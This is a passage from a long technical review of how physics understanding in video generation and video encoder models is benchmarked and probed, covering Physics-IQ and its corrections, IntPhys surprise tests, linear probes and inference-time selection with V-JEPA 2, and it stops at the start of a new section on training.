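*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test of this kind. The researchers staged 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle or a kettlebell dropping onto a pillow. Of these, 38 involved solid objects, 15 fluids, 8 light, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 videos of 8 seconds.

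A generator receives the first 3 seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that stretch if it can't take more. Most also receive a text description that doesn't give away the outcome. The generator then produces the next 5 seconds. A program marks the pixels where something moves, in both the real and the generated video, and makes four comparisons:

- where things move
- where and when they move
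- where and how much they move
- how far the pixel values differ

The first three metrics measure overlap, which is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where either does. A video of a ball that rolls along the right path at twice the right speed scores well on the first metric and badly on the second.

Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, because a domino never falls in exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore divide each overlap by the overlap between the two real takes:

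score = average of (overlap with the real video ÷ overlap between real takes) − extra pixel error

A second real recording of the same scene scores 100. For 2025 generators, the pixel term lowered the score by at most about three points, so the score mostly measures where and when things move.

Google's VideoPoet did best of the eight systems in the original test, scoring 29.5 when given the opening clip. Among systems given a single frame, Runway Gen 3 led with 22.8. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, partly because it kept inserting cuts although the prompt asked for a static shot.

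Yet Sora's videos looked the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance, and 75% to 87% of the time for the others. Across the eight systems, realism and physics scores had a correlation of −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2. This is good evidence that a realistic video can have bad physics, but eight systems are too few to show that the two are unrelated. Motamed and colleagues describe a Runway Gen 3 clip that was meant to show a burning match being lowered into water. Instead, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it, though each frame looked fine on its own.

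### Scores since 2025

The strongest results on the original Physics-IQ come from NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which *Cosmos 3* (2026) introduced in June.

| Input | Best score in the 2025 test | Cosmos3-Super | Cosmos3-Super, best of several clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 22.8 | 43.8 | 48.9 |
| 3-second clip | 29.5 | 59.7 | 63.4 |

In the last column, a separate model picks the most physically plausible of several generated clips. Even without this selection step, scores have roughly doubled since early 2025, but they are still far below those of a second real take.

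Some of the variation in these scores has little to do with physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 reference videos and found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of them and irrelevant motion, such as a rotating stand, in 59. Clearer prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3. They also removed the irrelevant motion and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally and pixel error makes up a quarter of the result. With all the changes, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six generators, and P-Video fell from fourth to last.

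A commercial generator's score also depends on the version tested, so it should be quoted with its date. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April, all with the original prompts.

In September 2026, the model in *StrucPhysVideo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) led the corrected test with a score of 45.5 from one frame. Cosmos3-Super scored 42.7, and the best closed model, MiniMax H3 Max, scored 36.2. The *StrucPhysVideo* model is an existing generator fine-tuned on 20,000 hours of video, half of it chosen for visible physical events, which raised its score from 37.9. Physics-IQ has been public since 2025 and developers now optimise for it, so some of the general rise in scores may be specific to this test.

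*CRONOS* (2026) partly tests how well video generators follow physics in real scenes. It began with simulated collisions, falls and objects that pass behind others, and MiniMax H3 and Cosmos3-Super had the highest success rates. The researchers then filmed similar events with three real objects and generated 315 more videos from the recordings, and the same two models led.

### Measuring the law instead of matching a film

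A generated video can resemble the real one without obeying the physical law behind it. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether videos obey such laws. For their test, which comes from the company Einsia.AI, eight generators each made four videos for each of 40 tasks, 1,280 in all. Each task starts from a prompt and an artificial image rather than a filmed scene, but the test covers far more kinds of event than the simulated tests.

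The researchers chose relations that hold at any scale. A ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed or the scale of the video. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in step even if one is heavier. A program tracks the objects, measures the relation and converts the error into points. A 20% error in the relation between a pendulum's length and its period earns half the points. The program gave an average of 97.5 out of 100 to 480 animations that obeyed the laws, so it scores correct motion accurately, at least in clean pictures.

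Physics makes up 85% of the overall score and consistency the other 15%. A language model judges consistency, which is whether the objects persist and the event takes place. The physics score counts only if the consistency score is at least 80 out of 100. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8. The table shows the three best generators on some of the tasks.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
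|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Charged spheres that repel each other | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Light reflecting from a mirror | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum period and length | 66.2 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Thrown ball | 29.1 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Ball in free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Up a rough slope and back down | 24.4 | 28.8 | 8.1 |
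| Floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Floating ice with a stone in it melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

A score of 15 usually means that the video was perfectly consistent but its physics was entirely wrong, so a total of 57.8 is a weaker result than it appears.

The generators do best when the right answer is a stable arrangement, such as water at the same level in connected vessels. They do badly when motion has to follow a rule over time or one event has to lead to another. The stone task requires both kinds of knowledge. While the ice floats, it displaces enough water to support the stone's weight, but once the stone sinks it displaces only its own volume, so the water level should fall. None of the eight generators earned any physics points on this task.

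Free fall is the most surprising failure, because its law is one of the first taught in physics and falling objects must be among the most common events on film. According to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), the eight generators averaged 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics. In the examples it shows, the balls fall at a nearly constant speed. A dropped ball should cover distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in equal time intervals. Slow motion would not explain the error, since the ratio stays the same at any constant playback speed.

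These scores can't always show why a model failed. For the hardest tasks, 56.9% of the videos passed the consistency check, compared with 89.4% for the easiest. MiniMax H3 scored zero on melting ice because the ice it generated didn't melt, so the task didn't test how it would have handled the water level.

### Several valid futures for one opening

Comparing a generated video with a single film can also count physically possible motion as an error. If a ball drops onto a peg and is equally likely to bounce one unit left or right, the film shows only one of the two outcomes. The table compares three generators by the average squared distance between the ball's generated and filmed positions.

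| What the generator produces | Squared error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Left half the time, right half the time | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 2 | 1 |
| A blur in the middle, where the ball never goes | 1 | 1 |

By squared error, the impossible blur scores best, and the generator with the correct odds only ties with one that ignores half the possible outcomes. Li and Wang (2026) show in *What One Sample Cannot See* that Physics-IQ has this weakness. They correct for it by generating two videos per opening and subtracting half the distance between them from the error. The last column applies this correction using the plain distance instead of its square, and the generator with the correct odds scores best.

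Blur helps reduce pixel error. Showing no motion can raise the overlap scores, because two videos without motion count as a perfect match. If a generator's moving pixels would overlap with the real ones by 0.3, showing no motion gives a higher expected score unless the probability that something moves is at least 77%.

Li and Wang found this effect in real generators when they cut the number of denoising steps. With 2 steps instead of 50, CogVideoX made blurrier videos that stopped moving early, yet its official score rose from 30.1 to 35.6. Its corrected score, on a scale where the true distribution gets 100, fell from 73.7 to 60.7. Corrected scores fell for all five generators tested. These results are a strong reason not to read much into a lead of a few points, such as the 2.8 points between the top two on the corrected prompts.

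They also point out that 14 of the 66 pairs of takes from the centre camera are the same file twice. These duplicates match perfectly, which inflates the measured overlap between real takes and makes the official scores slightly too low.

### Human and language-model judges

Judges can accept any plausible outcome, so they avoid the problem of scoring a video against a single film. Some tests use human judges. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos from five generators. Both percentages include any glitch, whether it is a briefly flickering shadow or a ball that passes through a table.

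People are very good at telling real physics from generated physics. In Motamed and colleagues' study, they judged a generated video more plausible than the real one in only 3 of 200 comparisons. They are much less reliable at ranking generated videos against each other. When Gao and colleagues had people rate the same videos, two people agreed on the order of 56.6% of pairs, counting ties, where random guessing would give about a third. The measuring program agreed with a person on 51.6% of pairs, and a language model that watched the video and scored its physics agreed on 43.4%.

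Many tests use language models as judges because they are cheap. For its PBench test, NVIDIA had them draft yes-or-no questions about each scene, which people then checked. Such questions work well for checking whether a cup is still on the table, but a yes or no can't show that the cup slid 20% too far. The judges can also get the physics wrong. In a test cited by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 88.4% of questions about objects correctly but only 64.6% of those about physics. *PVBench* (2026) responds to this weakness by measuring objects in the video along 46 dimensions.

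### A correct rule with the wrong starting state

A low score can also come from missing information. In the lamp study, this was the case for the generators that failed only when they started from a single picture. The same seems to happen in real scenes, since Cosmos3-Super gained 16 points on Physics-IQ when it received 3 seconds of video instead of one frame.

Li and Wang tested a smaller Cosmos model on 32 scenes to see whether motion explains such gains. Giving the model the real preceding second of video raised its corrected score by 9.7 points, while repeating the first frame made no detectable difference. On 15 of the scenes, shuffling the earlier frames lowered the score by 6.7 points compared with the correct order, so the order of the frames, which carries the motion, matters. Results from a single frame therefore understate how well these generators model dynamics, though a score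 of 59.7 from a full clip still leaves a large gap.

The free-fall result may have a similar cause. A ball that has already been falling for a while covers nearly equal distances in successive short intervals, and the first picture doesn't show whether the ball is already moving. But the task specifies a release from rest, so a generator that produces this motion has at least failed to infer the starting speed from the description.

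### Veo 3 and tasks without training

The broadest claim for video generators comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), in which Wiedemer and colleagues argued that video models may become general tools for vision, as language models did for text. Given a picture and a written instruction, Google DeepMind's Veo 3 could outline objects, find edges, solve mazes and simulate the use of tools, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. Three of the five researchers behind Physics-IQ, which found poor physics in the generators of early 2025, also worked on this study of a later model.

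Guo and colleagues were more sceptical the same year in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They found Veo 3 promising over short stretches but weak at long chains of cause and effect and at strict geometry, and concluded that it was not yet a reliable reasoner on its own.

Solving a maze is also weak evidence that a model has learned physical laws. The path only has to reach the exit without crossing a wall, at any speed, whereas a falling ball has to be in the right place in every frame. Veo 3 may have seen mazes solved in its training videos, even though it wasn't trained specifically for the task. DeepMind hasn't published those videos, but the internet has plenty of footage of people solving mazes.

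## What video models represent internally

A video generator may show an object falling incorrectly and still have the correct information in its activations, much as Othello-GPT represents a board that it never outputs. Tests of generated videos can't detect this, and they can't assess V-JEPA because it doesn't produce video. Researchers have therefore measured how models' internal predictions respond to impossible events and trained probes to read physical quantities from the activations.

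### Prediction error as surprise

Psychologists use the violation-of-expectation test to study whether a five-month-old baby understands that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. They show the baby two scenes that differ in one event, such as whether the ball is there when the screen comes down, and time how long the baby looks at each. A longer look at the impossible scene suggests that the baby expected something else.

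*IntPhys* (2018) adapted the test for machines. Its computer-rendered videos come in matched sets, and in the impossible videos an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to another place, often behind a screen. Of the later benchmarks, GRASP adds tests of support, gravity, inertia and collisions, and InfLevel uses more complicated scenes.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used V-JEPA's prediction error in place of the baby's looking time. V-JEPA is the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The test works like this:

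1. The encoder turns some past frames into a representation, and the predictor outputs the representation it expects for the next few frames.
2. The encoder receives the real next frames and produces their representation.
3. The distance between the two representations is the "surprise" at that moment.
4. The researchers repeat this along both videos of a pair. The video with the higher surprise is the model's answer for which one is impossible.

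Without labels or any training on these benchmarks, the model chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. These are best-case scores, because the score for each property uses whichever of several lengths of past video worked best.

VideoMAEv2, which learns to fill in the missing pixels of a masked video, stayed close to chance. So did the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received both videos and had to name the impossible one. Both language models are far behind current ones.

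Average scores hide large differences between kinds of event. Garrido and colleagues compared five copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks, because visual biases in some benchmark pairs let even untrained networks score above 50%. The table lists the properties on which V-JEPA did significantly better.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects persist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
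| IntPhys | Paths are continuous | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Hidden objects persist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Paths are continuous | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Hidden objects persist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain for collisions, solidity or constant colour on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. So it did best on whether objects keep existing and worst on what happens when they meet. Garrido and colleagues suspect the low frame rate is to blame, since the moment of contact could fall between frames. But the generators in the lamp study produced smooth video and still got impacts wrong. Collisions may be harder to learn by prediction because they are brief and their outcomes depend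 on speeds and masses.

On a private set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property, but the human scores were a weak benchmark. *IntPhys* reports that 540 online workers each rated 40 videos for plausibility, knowing only that some showed impossible events. On videos testing whether objects move along continuous paths, their scores were close to chance in some conditions, which the paper attributes to limited attention.

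Garrido and colleagues also found above-chance scores on IntPhys with a model of only 115 million parameters, and with one trained on only 128 hours of video. They take this as evidence that "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects and space that some psychologists think are innate, need not be built in. The results support that conclusion for object permanence but not for quantitative laws, because no pair in these tests requires a model to predict how fast a ball should fall.

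### IntPhys 2 and the case for more than visual data

LeCun co-wrote the V-JEPA study, and its result fits the argument that models should predict representations rather than pixels. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, complicates this. It introduces a harder benchmark with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of view.

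Each scene consists of four videos. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick and bounces off, and in another it passes through the brick. The other two show the same two motions without the brick, so rolling straight on is possible and suddenly changing course is impossible. A model therefore can't get the right answer from the ball's motion alone.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
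| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The first column weakens the claim that pixel prediction fails. Cosmos-4B, an NVIDIA video generator, scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2. Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because, like Sora, it has to keep the visual detail. The original claim rested on one pixel model, VideoMAEv2, which had learned to fill gaps in a video rather than continue it.

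No model does well in the second column. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is the best of several runs with different settings, and it amounts to 291 of 506 pairs, where guessing would give about 253. People also had a harder task than the models, because they judged one video at a time.

The failure could come from limited memory rather than a lack of physical knowledge. V-JEPA models process a short window of frames, such as 16 at a time. If a ball stays behind a wall for longer than the window lasts, the input contains no sign that there was a ball, and its disappearance can't raise the prediction error. Bordes and colleagues report that IntPhys 2 requires more memory than the older benchmarks, and they name this as one likely reason for the drop.

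Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether models need a different kind of video. Babies learn about objects from far less visual input than V-JEPA 2 received, but they see it from their own point of view. The researchers trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three young children's head cameras, and compared the model with three others on IntPhys 2.

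| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that more video, or video more like what a child sees, may not be enough. They suggest adding data on the child's own actions and movements, such as accelerometer readings.

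This experiment only weakly supports that idea. With about 500 pairs, luck alone shifts a score by around two points, so the four models are practically tied at the bottom of the scale, and a test that every model fails can't be used to identify what is missing. V-JEPA 2 scored 52% here and 57.5% in the other study, so the choice of settings seems to matter as much as the training data. The 472 hours are roughly 40 days of a toddler's waking life, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that this is far less than a child sees. No model in the comparison received action data, so the experiment doesn't test whether such data would help.

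### Physical plausibility a third of the way through the encoder

Surprise is a single number per moment, so it doesn't show where or in what form a network represents physics. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAEv2 to distinguish possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. Each impossible video is identical to a possible one up to a certain frame.

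In the early layers of all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probes did little better than chance. About a third of the way through the encoder, in a region Joseph and colleagues call the "physics emergence zone", their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 had a similar jump, but smaller versions didn't reliably have one.

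To find out what appears in the emergence zone, they rendered videos of a single ball rolling in a straight line with known speed, direction and acceleration. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the first layers on, but its direction became readable only in the emergence zone. Accuracy at telling shuffled videos from correctly ordered ones also jumped there, while accuracy at object counting and still-image recognition did not. The zone therefore seems to be where the network combines information over time.

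A physics engine represents a ball's velocity as two or three numbers and uses the same numbers for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues looked for a similar representation in video models and found several differences.

- Direction takes up dozens of dimensions. They trained a probe for direction, removed what it used from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until the probes failed. It took about 40 to 50 rounds, and up to 80 near the output. Plausibility took about 20.
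- Individual neurons respond most strongly to particular directions, and together they cover the full circle. Neurons in the visual cortex of primates encode direction in a similar way.
- Acceleration is readable at the same stage as velocity, whereas a physics engine would treat the two as separate steps of one calculation.
- Direction and plausibility share little. The activations that carry them lie at an average angle of 69°, and those for speed and plausibility at 81°, where 90° means no overlap. The overlap was no greater than between random sets of dimensions.

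Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders have separate representations for separate tasks and no compact physical state that all tasks reuse. The encoders spread direction over dozens of dimensions, which is good evidence for this conclusion. The low overlap between the representations of direction and plausibility is weaker evidence, because even a physics engine could produce it. An engine that checked a video for errors would need the ball's direction to predict its position, but it would then record the difference between the predicted and actual positions, which is a different quantity from direction. Many IntPhys violations, such as a cube that turns into a cone, don't involve direction at all.

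They also tested whether the two abilities depend on the same mechanism. In a transformer, attention heads pass information between patches of the video, and some heads in the emergence zone link only patches that are close together. The researchers blocked this local attention without retraining any of the network.

| What they blocked | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | Still-image recognition |
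|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Attention between patches close in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Attention between patches close in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, over a smaller neighbourhood | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Still-image recognition barely changed, so the damage is specific to tasks that depend on motion. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared mechanism, though it is probably shared only in part. Blocking attention across time reduced IntPhys accuracy to chance but left direction mostly readable, while the last condition destroyed the direction information but left IntPhys accuracy well above chance.

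### Running a video generator backwards

Probing a video generator is harder than probing an encoder. An encoder processes a clip once, and researchers can then read its activations. A generator starts from noise, so its activations normally correspond to a new video that nobody has labelled as physically possible or impossible.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solved this by running generators backwards from labelled clips. Write v for the velocity, the direction that the network predicts in flow matching, Z for the compressed video at some stage, t for how far the process has got, and Δt for the size of a step. A normal step is

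Z(t+Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t)

To go backwards, the researchers compress a real clip, take it as the end of the process, and subtract the velocity:

Z(t) ≈ Z(t+Δt) − Δt · v(Z(t+Δt), t+Δt)

This is only approximate, because an exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which hasn't been computed yet. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller. After 100 backward steps, the clip has become noise, and running the generator forwards from that noise recreates the clip with minor flaws. The activations along the way are roughly those the generator would have had if it had produced the clip itself.

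The study trained linear probes on each block of three video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, to classify individual IntPhys and InfLevel videos as physically possible or impossible. Halfway between noise and clean video, WAN's probes averaged 81.27% over both benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat every encoder in the comparison, including VideoMAE. When the probes could compare the two videos of a pair, the generators matched or exceeded the encoders.

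The same kind of probe scored 50% on the compressed video that the generators take as input. The compressed video must still contain information about the event, because a decoder can rebuild the video from it, including the vanishing ball. But that information can't be read out linearly until the generator's network has reorganised it. Training on denoising alone, with no goal of learning useful representations, was enough for the network to learn to do this.

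Probe accuracy depends on how closely the backward steps follow the generator's path. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the rebuilt clip looked nearly the same. A more accurate stepping method recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Esmati and colleagues also tested whether the activations encode a ball's starting position and velocity, using the simulated throws from Kang and colleagues' study. A linear readout recovered position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators, and velocity with an R² of 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two. The networks had received only video, with no numbers for either quantity. But a ball's velocity is visible in a clip as the distance it covers between frames. It would therefore be easy to read from a network that tracks positions well, whether or not the network has also learned the rule that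 turns a starting velocity into a parabola.

### What is left of the case for latent prediction

A model can pick up intuitive physics without predicting in a learned representation space, although the 2025 results suggested otherwise. Cosmos-4B passed the surprise test on IntPhys, and probes decode a signal from the three denoising generators at least as well as from V-JEPA 2.

The ten-point lead of 81.27% over 71.36% is less reliable because the scores average over all the blocks of each network, which favours networks whose signal is spread through all their blocks. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's signal was close to chance in the first third of the network and very strong in the middle, so its average understates its best layers.

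A third probing study, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), didn't find the generators ahead. It used two benchmarks with strict scoring. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones, which happens one time in six by chance. On Minimal Video Pairs, a pair counts only if the answers for both videos are right, which happens one time in four by chance. Most of the Minimal Video Pairs videos in this test come from InfLevel and GRASP. The researchers compared a linear probe, which receives the average of all the activations, with a small attention network that receives them in sequence.

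| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Video Pairs, linear | Video Pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 25% | 25% |

The models' ranking depends on the probe. LTX-Video, the only generator, comes first or second with linear probes and last with the attention network. V-JEPA scores highest on one benchmark and VideoMAE, a pixel predictor, scores highest on the other. The IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, so some of the gaps there are also noise. V-JEPA 2's score of 66.0% varied by about 12 points between repeated runs.

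In the surprise test, V-JEPA chose the right video in 62% of InfLevel pairs and 66% of GRASP pairs. In the table, an attention probe trained on nearly 3,000 pairs, largely from the same two benchmarks, classified both videos correctly in 95% of pairs. The probe may have found physics that the prediction error doesn't reflect. It may also have learned what impossible videos in these benchmarks tend to look like. Punzo and colleagues split the data so that no pair or event appears in both the training and test sets, but both sets contain the same kinds of scene.

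These studies suggest that denoising and pixel prediction can both produce a readable plausibility signal, and nobody has shown that one training objective is clearly best. V-JEPA still has an advantage in the surprise test, which uses the model's own error and needs no labels. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) tested LikePhys, a similar label-free score for generators that judges a video by how well the generator denoises it. LikePhys did poorly, scoring a plausible video above an implausible one 49% to 63% of the time, depending on the generator.

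All of these models have some difficulty with harder scenes. When Esmati and colleagues applied their probes to single videos from IntPhys 2, the generators and encoders all scored between about 55% and 68%.

### Readable layers and layers that matter

In the Othello studies, editing the internal board representation that a probe had found changed the network's moves, which showed that the network used that representation. There is not yet equally clear evidence of this kind for video models.

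Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of a video generator at a time as it made a video. They then ran the generation process in reverse on the result and used their probes to score its plausibility. The probes were most accurate in the later-middle blocks, such as block 22 of 30 in WAN, but noise did the most harm in the early blocks, peaking around blocks 3 to 5. In CogVideoX the first few blocks mattered most, and in LTX-Video both the early and the late ones did.

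The signal is easiest to read in later blocks than those where the generator is most sensitive to noise. Esmati and colleagues suggest that physical structure forms early and only becomes easy to read later. A simpler explanation is that every later block works on the output of the early ones, so noise in the early blocks damages everything, including shapes and colours. The experiment has no control for this, such as the still-image test that Joseph and colleagues used. The judge is also one of the probes under discussion, and it may react to any oddity in the picture.

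In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a linear probe on layer 5 of a small VideoMAE to tell impossible IntPhys videos from possible ones, with about 70% accuracy. Alam then tried to control the signal directly by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. A large enough multiple made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and reversing the sign made it classify every video as possible.

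Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered. But the effect follows from arithmetic. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the average activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive result means "impossible". If we add α·w/|w| to h, the result becomes

w·h + b + α|w|

which is larger by the same amount for any video and any network, even one with random weights. Another of Alam's findings is that adding the vector after layer 5 has no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that physics is localised there. The probe reads layer 5, though, and nothing that happens later can change it. The experiment would need to measure something downstream, such as the pixels that VideoMAE fills in.

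Joseph and colleagues steered V-JEPA 2's representation of a ball's direction of motion and measured the result with probes. Changing a single dimension left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, while changing all the dimensions they had found brought it within half a degree. This supports their conclusion that direction is spread across many dimensions, but they did not test whether steering changed the model's predictions about the ball.

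### Choosing videos by a generator's own signal

Engineers can use a signal inside a network even if nobody knows how the network uses it. A video generator produces a different video each time it is sampled, and some obey physics better than others. Tang and colleagues used activations inside the generator to pick out the better videos before they were finished.

One study used about 3,600 videos from seven generators, which people had rated for physical common sense. It compressed each video, added noise, passed it through CogVideoX and trained a probe on the activations. The signal was modest: the probe ranked a plausible video above an implausible one about 65% of the time overall, and between 53% and 71% of the time within the videos of a single generator. A probe trained on one generator's videos and tested on another's was right only 54% of the time, close to chance. Ranking the videos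 by ratings of general visual quality was right 56% of the time, so picture quality doesn't explain the whole signal.

Tang and colleagues then trained a small scoring network for each generator. Their method starts four videos from different noise, drops the two lowest-scoring ones partway through, later drops another, and finishes only the last. On PhyGenBench, a 160-prompt test graded partly by a language model, the smaller CogVideoX scored 0.515 with this method. Finishing all four videos and then choosing one gave the same score but took 778 seconds instead of 490.

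The physics signal added about 0.025 to the 0.490 that generator scored when the researchers dropped videos at random. The improvement looks larger against the generator's published score without selection, 0.370, but that score comes from another group's run, and the two set-ups probably differ. The researchers attribute much of the gain to generating several videos, which can't be right, because a video picked at random from four is on average no better than a single one.

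They also used the scoring network to steer generation, nudging each unfinished video in the direction that raised its score. This raised the larger CogVideoX from 0.363 to 0.496 but did not improve WAN. A language model that compared WAN's videos rated 157 of 160 pairs as ties.

### V-JEPA 2 as a judge of generated videos

Using a separate model as the judge worked better. In Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, researchers at Meta and several universities described WMReward, which turns the surprise test into a quality score. V-JEPA 2 receives a few frames of a generated video and predicts the representation of the next few. The score for that window is

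surprise = 1 − cos(predicted representation, actual representation)

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. The window slides along the video, and the average is the video's surprise. The generator makes 16 videos, and the system keeps the one with the lowest surprise. No model needs further training.

The table shows scores on Physics-IQ, which compares a generated continuation with a film of the real event. In every column except the first, a judge chose one of 16 videos.

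| Generator and input | No selection | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, 3-second clip | 55.2 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| Sora 2, one frame | 42.3 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Wan 2.2, one frame | 38.3 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
| MAGI-1, one frame | 29.8 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 |

V-JEPA 2 improved every generator by four to seven points, while VideoMAE's error in filling in pixels and the judgment of the language model Qwen3-VL hardly helped. This is the best evidence so far that V-JEPA 2's prediction error is more useful than a pixel predictor's, because the score comes from real films and the researchers trained no probe. The results also show that part of a generator's trouble with physics lies in sampling, since MAGI-1 can already produce better videos than it usually does.

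Yuan and colleagues also tried guiding each video towards lower surprise while the generator was making it. On its own, guidance changed MAGI-1's score from 55.2 to 55.0, but combined with selection it gave 62.0. They report that an official run of this combination scored 62.64 and won a Physics-IQ challenge at a 2025 conference. Each guided video takes about five times as long to generate, and the method generates 16 candidates, so one finished video takes about 80 times the usual computing time. Most of the benefit of selection comes from the first four candidates.

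A low surprise score could also reward videos in which little happens, because a still scene is easy to predict. Li and Wang showed that missing motion can raise a Physics-IQ score too, and the six measures of visual quality that Yuan and colleagues report don't include the amount of motion. Their human study eases this worry somewhat. When raters compared selected and guided MAGI-1 videos with ordinary ones and had a preference, they preferred the physics of the selected and guided videos by small but real margins, 55% of the time on Physics-IQ scenes and 59% of the time on videos made from text prompts.

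V-JEPA 2 also doesn't receive the prompt. With text prompts, choosing among eight guided videos raised the share of MAGI-1 videos that a language model passed on physics from 25.0% to 33.1%, but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 44.8%. Human raters, however, found that MAGI-1 followed the prompts no less well.

V-JEPA 2 can judge generated videos even though it barely beats guessing on IntPhys 2, probably because the two tasks involve different kinds of mistakes. Generators tend to make visible errors, such as objects that melt into each other, while IntPhys 2 uses objects that go out of sight and come back wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 is still weak on material properties such as weight and friction. They attribute this to its limited training data, though it may be impossible to tell weight from film at all, as with the suitcase.

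## Teaching physics with force labels, simulated videos and rewards

Picking the best of 16 clips improves what a viewer sees but does not change the generator. Engineers can change it by training it further on physical information, which may come from a known push, a simulated clip, a score for obeying a law, or another network's internal representation. The model remains a general video generator with no equation of motion inside it.

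### Pushes and wind as inputs

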